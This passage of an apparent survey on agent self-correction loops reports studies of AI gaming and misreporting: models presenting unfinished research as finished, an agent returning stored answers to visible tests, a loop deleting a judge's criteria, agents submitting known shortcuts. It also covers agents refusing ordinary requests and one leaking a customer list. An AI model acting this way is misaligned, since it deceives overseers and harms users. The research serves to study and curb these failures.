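The value of revising depends on how likely the draft is to be wrong and whether the model could fix it. Confidence estimates only the chance of an error, so low confidence alone is not enough to decide when to revise.

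The chance that a draft is wrong isn't enough to decide whether to revise it, as two hypothetical drafts show. Assume that fixing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one count equally, and ignore the computation used. The first draft has a 30% chance of being wrong, probably through a slip in arithmetic. A review would fix such an error 60% of the time and spoil a right answer 5% of the time. Revising adds 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 to the chance of a right answer and takes away 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, for a gain of 14.5 percentage points. The second draft has a 70% chance of being wrong because the model doesn't know the relevant fact. A review would fix the error 5% of the time and spoil a right answer 20% of the time, so revising loses 2.5 points. A rule based only on doubt would revise the second draft before the first.

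Models often keep getting hard problems wrong when they retry them. When Cao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 try 100 problems four times each, it got 47 of them wrong every time. An agent that doubts its answer to one of those 47 is right to doubt it, but would do better to look something up or ask someone than to try again.

### Gates that help and gates that get in the way

Zhang trained gates on examples where revision helped or did harm, so that they predict the effect of a revision instead of relying on doubt alone. Each gate uses only information from the first response, including measures of the model's confidence and whether the answer was readable. Because the gate acts before the model writes a revision, it can save computation, unlike a rule that waits for the revision and then picks between the two answers.

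A gate has to beat two simple policies, never revising and always revising. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7 | 40.4 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
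| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

The strongest result for gates is Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revising every answer lost 8.5 points, but the revisions that the gate allowed gained 5.2. BoolQ may suit gates unusually well because its answers are yes or no. A model that changes a wrong answer always corrects it, so predicting which answers are wrong largely predicts which ones revision will fix.

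The gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B gave up a gain of nearly 28 points from revising. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gate avoided almost all of the 41-point fall that came from always revising, but never revising would have been simpler and slightly more accurate.

Zhang also tried choosing one of the three policies for each combination of model and benchmark. The procedure picked the gate in 24 of 28 cases on BoolQ, but in only 11 of 28 on GSM8K and 15 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy scored lower than the first answers.

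Zhang calls all these gate results exploratory. He couldn't trace every result to a saved configuration or confirm that every gate was tested on questions not used to train or tune it, so some of the gains may be inflated. A gate also needs labeled examples for training, and Zhang didn't test whether a gate trained on one task works on another.

### A harness that acts on confidence

Cao and colleagues found that models' confidence had little consistent effect on how long they reasoned. Their harness makes the connection from outside, in five steps:

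1. Before solving the problem, the model rates its feeling of knowing the answer, as in the researchers' confidence tests, and gives a short reason.
2. The model solves the problem with that rating and reason in its prompt.
3. In the same reply, it rates its confidence in the answer and explains the rating.
4. A small classifier turns the two ratings into an estimate of whether the answer is right. If the estimate is high enough, the loop stops. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four attempts in all. The new prompt includes its earlier answers, confidence ratings and stated doubts, and tells it to use a different method. It leaves out the earlier reasoning.
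5. If there were several attempts, a fresh call to the model reads the answers and reasoning in random order and picks one. It doesn't see the confidence ratings, and it can't write a new answer.

The classifier comes from the same confidence tests, which use 100 problems separate from the test benchmarks. Each model has its own classifier because a confidence of 0.8 can mean different things for different models.

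Step 4 hides the earlier reasoning because it could lead a new attempt to repeat the same mistake, as wrong drafts did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Step 5 hides the confidence ratings because they hardly vary between attempts at the same problem, so they would barely help the selector choose.

In one example, the model had to find the resistance of a network of 20 identical resistors from a diagram. It misread the layout and answered 4*R* with a confidence of 0.72, which was too low to end the loop. On the second attempt, it recounted the cells, read the layout correctly and answered 2*R*. Its confidence rose enough for the loop to end. The first calculation followed from the misread diagram, so checking the arithmetic alone would probably have missed the error.

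The harness raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% across 1,859 questions on expert-level science, programming and visual reasoning, at about 2.7 times the cost of a single pass. Self-Refine reached 52.4%, and having a model choose the final answer after four independent attempts reached 53.7%. The harness used fewer attempts than the four-attempt method, averaging 2.4.

Before selection, the harness also had at least one right answer on 62.2% of questions, compared with 60.5% for the four independent attempts. This suggests that the earlier answers and doubts steered the model towards something new. The final score was only 56.9% because the selector missed some of the right answers.

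Accuracy improved most on the questions where the model was initially least confident, rising from 16% to 42%. It rose from 36% to 55% on the middle group and fell from 67% to 64% on the most confident group. Coding results followed a similar pattern, rising from 55.0% to 74.6% on hard problems and falling from 95.4% to 94.7% on easy ones.

To find out which parts mattered, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on 100 of the test problems:

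| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Single pass | 44.0% |
| Full harness | 47.0% |
| Random retries, same average number of attempts | 45.7% |
| No rating before solving | 45.0% |
| No rating after solving | 42.0% |
| Hand-made formula instead of the classifier | 42.0% |
| Retries see nothing from earlier attempts | 45.0% |
| Retries see the earlier reasoning in full | 40.0% |
| Last of four attempts, with no selection | 40.0% |

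Every change lowered the score, but the sample is too small to say much about any of them. The 95% confidence interval for the full harness (37% to 57%) includes every other score in the table. Random retries achieved more than half of the harness's three-point gain, so on this evidence much of the benefit may come from having several attempts and a selector.

The confidence ratings look more useful on another measure, the accuracy of answers that were not revised. When the full harness stopped after one attempt, that attempt was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the decision to stop was random. The random figure is close to the model's ordinary accuracy. The ratings therefore helped identify answers that didn't need revision, though their effect on the final score is uncertain.

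Sonnet 4.6 is also a favourable choice of model, because it was the only one of nine whose ratings passed all of the researchers' checks for ranking and calibration. They ran no other model through the full harness, and they haven't tested the harness on long agent tasks, where a second attempt may have to start by undoing the first.

*Think²* (2026) gives another reason to be selective. It tripled the rate of successful self-correction by prompting models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work in a fixed sequence. But imposing the full sequence on every task could burden ordinary models, so the method also includes a controller that adjusts the effort to the task.

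### Convergence checks and rollback

Once a loop has started, the harness needs a rule for ending it. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, borrowed theirs from control engineering, the field behind thermostats and autopilots. After each draft, their system estimates how serious its errors are. The score, from 0 to 1, combines disagreement among five separate solutions, the model's lowest confidence in any step, and a check that each step follows from the last:

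```
severity = 0.40 × (share of solutions that disagree with the majority)
         + 0.35 × (1 − lowest confidence in any step)
         + 0.25 × (1 if any step fails the logic check, otherwise 0)
```

In one problem, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. The model added the two discounts and answered 35%. Two of the five solutions disagreed with the majority, the model's confidence in the faulty step was 35%, and that step failed the logic check. The severity was 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.64. The system prompted the model to redo the step by multiplying, because the second discount applied to the reduced price. The model calculated 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and corrected its answer to 32%.

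Four rules govern the loop:

- It stops when the severity changes by less than 0.05 between rounds.
- If the model returns to the answer it gave two rounds earlier, the system picks the version with the lowest severity.
- If the severity rises by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous draft.
- It never runs more than three rounds.

With GPT-4, the system scored 79.8% on 440 reasoning tasks, compared with 58.4% without correction. The best alternative, which generates questions to verify its answer and then answers them, scored 73.6%. Removing rollback lowered the system's score to 77.1%, and removing all the stopping rules lowered it to 76.7%.

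Wu and colleagues built those tasks with GPT-4's help. Most contain a planted error of one of the three types that the system checks for, which gives it an advantage. On 500 problems from MATH, the system's lead over the same alternative was smaller, at 3.2 points. A simpler version that checked only for disagreement among the five solutions, with at most two rounds, still scored 77.9% on the original tasks, so the more elaborate error detection added less than two points.

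The stopping rules also reduced the rate of "overshoot", the researchers' term for corrections that make an answer worse, from 17.5% to 8.2%. However, the system counts an overshoot whenever its own severity score rises by more than 0.1, so these rates don't measure how often a right answer became wrong.

The convergence rule has a similar weakness. If a model repeats a wrong answer with the same confidence each time, the severity score hardly changes and the loop stops. Rollback restores the better draft only if the severity score ranks the drafts correctly. Both rules prevent a lot of pointless work, but neither can correct an inaccurate score.

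### Handing the task to a stronger model

If a model keeps failing, a different model may do better. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI-LM, a system that switches models when the first one fails to solve a problem. A fast model proposes a solution, and ordinary software checks it and describes any errors. The model then revises for a limited number of rounds, at most 15 in the experiments. If it runs out of rounds or stops improving, a slower reasoning model takes over.

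The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters on two kinds of task, graph colouring and debugging. In graph colouring, the model must colour a network's points so that no two connected points match. The checker calculates the share of connections whose ends have different colours, and the loop stops when this share reaches 100%. In debugging, the checker runs the program's tests.

SOFAI-LM fixed 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model alone. It solved 42% of the colouring problems on networks of 25 points, compared with 2% for the reasoning model.

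Escalation probably explains little of this, at least for colouring, because a reasoning model that solves 2% of the problems can't fix many failed attempts. The main difference is that the fast model got repeated feedback from a reliable checker, and the reasoning model working alone did not. For debugging, the checker ran the hidden tests that determined the score and showed the model a failing case with the expected output.

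Passing on earlier attempts and feedback at the handover helped the reasoning model with debugging but hurt it with colouring, where it did best with only the original problem. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a bug is usually local, so a nearly correct program is a good place to start. In a colouring problem, fixing one conflict can create another elsewhere, so a failed attempt may only mislead the model.

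### Asking a person

The Oslo agent could have asked the organisers whether "05/06" meant May or June, and they could have answered in one word. No other model could have told it for certain. Asking a question is another kind of computation in Russell and Wefald's sense. Its value depends on whether the answer would change what the agent does, and is reduced by the disruption to the person asked.

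Agents seldom ask for clarification when a task is incomplete. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. On incomplete tasks, they asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw.

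Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to all the constraints.

| What was unclear | Success | Estimated success with answers |
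| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers from the user would have helped most when the goal was missing, which is easy to notice because the agent doesn't know what to produce. Missing constraints are far more dangerous because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly above their 76.5% success rate with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that the user hadn't mentioned.

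The estimates are optimistic because they assume that the user supplies everything the agent lacks. But scoring agents without answering their questions is unfair to those that ask, because a run that stops for a reply can't finish. Without answers, NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points below that of Codex, another harness, but in the estimates it was 6.4 points above.

Timing matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the task. They expected the value of the information to fall as the agent took more actions that depended on it:

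```
value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))
```

Here *C*(*t*) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. These are the percentages of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three tries, on a set of short tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) and on software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro):

| Information arrives | Goal, tool use | Input data, tool use | Goal, software repair |
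| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 |
| 10% of the way | 78 | 46 | 86 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal early on but not at all by 70% of the way through. The claim in the abstract is stronger: a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That doesn't hold for software repair, where agents that learned the goal at 90% still did far better than agents that never learned it. One likely reason is that agents can rewrite their earlier code. The groups are small, with about 20 combinations of task and model for each goal column. In a third benchmark, which used office tasks, the timing of goal information had no clear effect.

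When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask questions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Sonnet 50%, which would be too late for most of the benefit in the tool-use tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Sonnet but completed only 3% of them, compared with Sonnet's 11%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.2's questions were worse.

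Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask for help. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which learned to ask according to the value of the answer, judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases, across both vague and clear instructions. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions, but an agent that always asked would have scored 100% on that measure. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a question is useful only if the user can answer it. The study used 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate which kinds of missing information affect success most.

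A harness can also use fixed rules to decide when to hand a task to a person. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, added a monitor that calls for help when an agent repeats an action, takes too long or faces a task that looks too complex. The success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, but handovers can't explain a rise this large, because the monitor handed over only three of 517 tasks and only one of those succeeded.

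Data from ordinary use are more encouraging than the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before an action.

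Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Product features, such as a mode for planning before any changes, may also prompt some of the questions. Claude itself classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping. The study didn't measure whether the answers improved the work, so it can't show how many of the questions were worth the interruption.

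## Loops that optimise a flawed score

A harness can request several revisions, score them all and keep the one with the highest score, instead of predicting whether a revision will help. A revision can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so always keeping the top score also selects for the scorer's mistakes.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose an agent writes ten revised versions of a program, each of which would succeed on 70% of inputs in use. The harness tests each version on a different random sample of 50 inputs, so the scores vary by chance around 70%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 80%. The harness keeps the version with the highest score, but that version still succeeds on only 70% of inputs in use.

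Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the best candidate's score overstates its real gain:

```
overstatement = κ × σ × (1 − h²)
```

Here *κ* (kappa) is how far the best of several random draws is expected to exceed their average, in standard deviations. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and *h*² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences. The ten programs are equally good, so *h*² is zero and the overstatement is 1.54 × 6.5, or ten points. If *h*² were one half, half of the winner's lead would be real.

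The formula assumes normally distributed errors and new test items for every choice. Most loops reuse the same items, so Hu and Tang also measured the effect of reuse. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, classifying bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

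The curse is most misleading when little room for improvement remains. In one set of runs, Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 test items, its measured accuracy rose 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 points on bank messages. On the unused items, however, accuracy fell 2.2 points on question sorting and stayed the same on bank messages.

### When the agent adapts to the score

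In the cases discussed so far, the scorer's errors were random, and nothing in the loop searched for them. An agent that sees its score can do more damage, because it can learn which of the scorer's errors raise that score. This makes the agent more likely to engage in reward hacking, which is raising a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer, a harness that picks from ten independent attempts will have an exploit among them only about 0.1% of the time. But an agent that reads its scores and adjusts can move towards the flaw, making later attempts much more likely to exploit it.

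McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Honesty to Subterfuge* with tasks that gave a high reward only for dishonest work, such as presenting unfinished research as finished. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. The researchers then showed the model its reward, asked it to reflect and let it try again with its earlier attempts in the prompt. It then gamed the task in 2% of runs, and stronger models did so in up to 97%. Honest work could not earn a high reward, so these rates don't show how often a model would choose gaming over an honest route to the same score.

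A flawed score can mislead a loop when its errors favour some answers over others and the agent can produce the favoured answers. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge adding the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly, so that kind of error doesn't mislead the loop.

### A writer and judge that shared a history

Reward hacking can appear even when a model only follows feedback on its writing. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both writer and judge in a loop like Self-Refine's. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge gave advice and scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the writer then revised it.

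The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. People and the model judge gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revisions much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 as writer and judge, the gap was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

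Pan and colleagues independently varied whether the writer and the judge could see one earlier round or three. With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when both saw the same history, and larger with three shared rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when one saw more than the other.

Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model make the same misjudgements when they read the same text. The model's general preferences can't fully explain these misjudgements, because a fresh GPT-3.5 judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. A long history alone can't explain them either, because a judge that saw three rounds didn't show a significant gap when the writer saw only one. However, with 23 essays in each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest gap.

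A concurrent study by a different team, whose first author is also named Pan, looked at side effects of feedback loops. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, a model that repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic, as measured with simulated users. This can happen even if the engagement score is accurate, because it leaves out something else people care about.

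### Model judges as targets

A judge can also be too unreliable to guide a loop even if no agent exploits it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a Gemini model converted 476 images of financial tables into web code and revised each result seven times, using a judge's scores and lists of errors. Kim scored every version against the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1, and average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772.

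Some revisions were better than the first draft, so always picking the best of the eight versions would have raised quality by 0.019. But the versions the judge rated highest were 0.006 to 0.018 worse than the first drafts, depending on how ties were broken. On a second set of 272 tables, the judge's choices achieved between a fifth and just over a quarter of the possible gain. On 99 of the financial tables, quality fell just as much when Kim replaced the judge's comments with a general request to improve the table, so bad advice didn't cause the decline.

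A loop can also adapt to a judge's preferences without improving the agent's work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract review and code assessment. One loop changed an agent's prompt so that its explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

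In another loop, a model rewrote a code judge's instructions and deleted its marking criteria. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5. People's ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's old scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the new instructions, even though they had made the judge useless.

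Wahi also tried to make the code judge agree more often with the reference ratings. Four rounds of changes to the judge's criteria and checks did not improve agreement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. A model had produced most of the reference ratings, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

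Software tests are harder to game than a model judge, but an agent can still fit its program to the tests it sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file reader to an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features as real users would. The benchmark's "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

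Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under three search methods. The gap tended to be larger on bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

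The clearest case of selecting for a flaw in the score came from a search for a C compiler. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that returned stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The harness selected the second program because it compared only visible scores.

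Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. This stretches the term, because an agent that honestly tried to combine features and failed would have the same gap. Close human supervision didn't remove the gap in a compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which were absent from the tests used during its development.

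An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper as an appendix, measured the effect of a larger budget. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, which were timed first alone and then as part of a full training run for an AI model. The share of tasks with a visible speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. On SpecBench, the gap also grew with more search in several set-ups, but it stayed fairly flat in typical runs of a method that refined one program and kept its best-scoring version.

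The models' ranking on this failure depended on the task. In the earlier study, Claude Opus 4.5 improved the visible score without improving the real one in 84.0% of graphics tasks, the highest rate of the three models tested. On a set of algorithm problems it had the lowest rate, 33.3%. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on graphics tasks (70.5%) and the highest on algorithm problems (55.7%).

### A rule against shortcuts

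If agents take shortcuts because nobody told them not to, a clear rule should help. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested this with three prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. In half of the runs, the prompt also warned the agent against such shortcuts. These are the shares of runs that two model judges classified as reward hacking:

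| Model | No rule | With the rule | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | −5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | +8.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | +0.6 |
| All runs | 60.2% | 54.0% | −6.2 |

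The rule helped GPT-5.4 a lot and the other models little or not at all. Kimi's low rate is misleading because Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged any, its rate was 46.8%.

The figures without the rule are hard to interpret as cheating. In one task, the visible test records came from the same sources as the training records, while the hidden ones came from new sources. The basic prompt didn't mention the hidden data, and using knowledge of a source is sensible if that source will appear again. The judges also counted ordinary overfitting to the visible data as reward hacking. The 54.0% rate is stronger evidence of cheating because those agents had received an explicit warning.

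Most agents had also noticed the problem. In runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven models named the shortcut or questioned their method at least 88% of the time, then submitted the result anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the agents monitored their work but did not use what they noticed to control it. Telling agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference either. Prasad and colleagues found reward hacking in 40 of 71 runs (56%) with this instruction and 35 of 63 (56%) without it.

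### Hidden tests and fixed checks

Hidden tests protect most directly against an inflated score. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had not used for selection, the average bias disappeared. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but an error of that size can still hide a small improvement.

These items stay reliable only until the harness uses them to choose what to keep, because the winner's curse then applies to them too. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a self-modified agent harness that got a perfect security score on the tasks that guided its changes, and calls that score an artefact.

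A larger or richer set of selection tests can improve the result itself, but not reliably. Using 256 test items instead of 16 raised the real gain of Hu and Tang's smallest model on question sorting from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but had no clear benefit on maths. Stricter rules for accepting a change did no better overall than keeping whatever scored higher. On SpecBench, visible tests that combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but showing agents more tests on the compiler task widened it by 25 points.

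Wahi's remedy is to let fixed software rules overrule the model judge. The software limits the size of each change to the prompt, checks that the new prompt still produces readable output, and undoes changes that lower the pass rate on training cases. Wahi also keeps some cases hidden and plants a "canary", a case that no agent can pass without cheating, so a perfect score suggests that the agent has found the answers. One contract-review agent appeared to pass all 47 cases when it had access to old result files, but passed 68.1% after Wahi removed that access.

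Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. Six were changes that the model reviewer had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those six are a good reason to test changes after approval. The total is less convincing because it includes the deleted marking criteria, which only a human audit caught, according to another part of the report. It also includes two changes that broke a limit on added examples, and that limit may have been stricter than the one the agent had been told to follow. The evidence comes from one family of models, mostly on sets of fewer than 20 cases.

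### Reviewing the trajectory for gaming

An agent could also review its own trajectory for signs of gaming. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, the harness sometimes showed the model its past changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the test. If the model thought so, later prompts included the warning. These are the rates of reward hacking:

| When the model reviewed its work | Graphics tasks | Algorithm problems |
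| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The success of review after 15% of steps may be due to chance, since there is no obvious reason it would work when review after 10% or 20% doesn't. Review after each new best score reduced gaming on the graphics tasks but increased it on the algorithm problems, of which there were only ten. Review also didn't change the selection rule, so the harness could still keep a program that the model had flagged.

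Evidence of gaming is also hard to find. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 trajectories in which research agents had gamed their tasks. The median trajectory had 264 commands and more than a million characters of text, but only one of its commands was part of an exploit.

### Agents that gamed less after many rewrites

Gaming rose between 10 and 100 steps, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where more iteration did not make it worse. The system in that study repeatedly rewrote the code of a research agent, tested each version on a range of AI research tasks and kept the best. Over eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

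The researchers then tested three of the agents on graphics-processor tasks that had not been used in the selection. The original agent gamed 55% of them, the version from step 47 gamed 39%, and the version from step 85 gamed 32%. The company's own agent, which took two years of human work, gamed 39%.

This is probably because the system chose which agents to keep by grading them on hidden data, so an agent couldn't improve its chances by gaming the scores it saw while working. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test this by running the same process with visible scores, and they couldn't tell which rewrites caused the decline. The final agent's prompts also included an instruction to prefer solutions that would work on unseen data. This instruction may have helped, although the rule in BaitBench had little effect on most models.

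The result shows that more iteration does not always lead to more gaming. Agents had more chances to exploit a visible score when it was used for selection over more rounds, but they gamed less after more rounds of selection by a hidden score. The evidence for this decline is tentative because the researchers measured it in only one of three runs, on 38 tests. The share of tests gamed fell from 39% to 32%, a difference of three tests, and the final agent still gamed 12.

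## Effects on safety

A feedback loop can go wrong when it optimizes a safety score, just as it can with a test score. The easiest way for an agent to avoid harm is to do nothing, so a loop that rewards only safety may produce an agent that refuses ordinary requests. A useful evaluation therefore has to measure whether the agent's text is safe, whether its actions are safe, and whether it completes the task safely.

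Suppose a company asks an agent to send its customer list to an outside marketing agency. One agent explains the privacy risks but sends the list anyway, so only its text is safe. Another refuses, which keeps both its text and action safe but leaves the task undone. A third completes the task safely by asking whether the agency needs the phone numbers, removing them and sending the rest.

### Safer text and safer actions

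A model's good results on text are weak evidence that it will act safely. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored four models' answers on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and fairness, and separately tested the models in 400 scenarios where they could use tools. GPT-5.3's answers failed the text check less often than GPT-5.2's (9.4% against 17.0%), but GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls in more of its runs (16.8% against 8.0%).

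The researchers then added checks of different kinds. These are averages for the four models:

| Check | Runs with unsafe tool calls | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6% | 70.2% |
| The agent's text | 8.1% | 71.0% |
| Each tool call, before it runs | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Each tool call, with a revised plan after a block | 7.1% | 71.3% |

Unsafe calls fell by a third without any loss of completed tasks. Most of the reduction came from the check itself, and the extra 0.6 points from revising the plan could easily be chance. A chart in the same paper shows completion at 34% to 38%, so the completion rate is uncertain, but the chart also shows no loss. The researchers work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, which is another reason for an outside test.

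Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception to the general pattern. Checking its text cut its unsafe runs from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking its tool calls cut them only to 6.8%. Verma and colleagues think this is because Claude usually doesn't make the tool call when it refuses in words.

Rewriting an answer until it passes a check can also make it less useful. When a separate safety-tuned model rewrote 426 failed answers, 96.9% of them passed, but their average usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5. When the original model revised its own answers using the same kind of feedback, usefulness stayed high at 4.78, but only 60.3% passed. RAIL Guard's scores determined which answers passed, so the 96.9% partly measures how well the rewriting model met its scoring criteria.

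### Before and after an irreversible action

The customer list comes from a test case in *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The agent read the file, leaked it to the agency, and only then warned the user, accurately, that it contained names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Usually only the final version of a written answer matters, so the accuracy identity counts a repaired answer the same as one that was right from the start. That assumption does not hold for irreversible actions, because a later correction doesn't remove the harm.

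Suppose 1% of an agent's actions would leak private data, errors are independent, and a job takes 200 actions. The chance of at least one leak is then:

```
no review:                         1 − 0.99^200  = 87%
90% of leaks caught beforehand:    1 − 0.999^200 = 18%
90% of leaks caught afterwards:    1 − 0.99^200  = 87%
```

Reviewing an action after it is taken may still limit the damage, for example by cancelling a shared link before anyone opens it. The reviewer also has better information at that point because it can see what happened. A reviewer that acts beforehand has to predict the result, as the GPT-4o reviewer did when it roughly halved policy violations on τ²-bench. It makes sense to review payments, deletions and messages to outsiders beforehand despite the weaker information, and to let an agent act first and correct its mistakes when it is editing a draft or running code in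 a sandbox.

### MENTOR: rules, then revision

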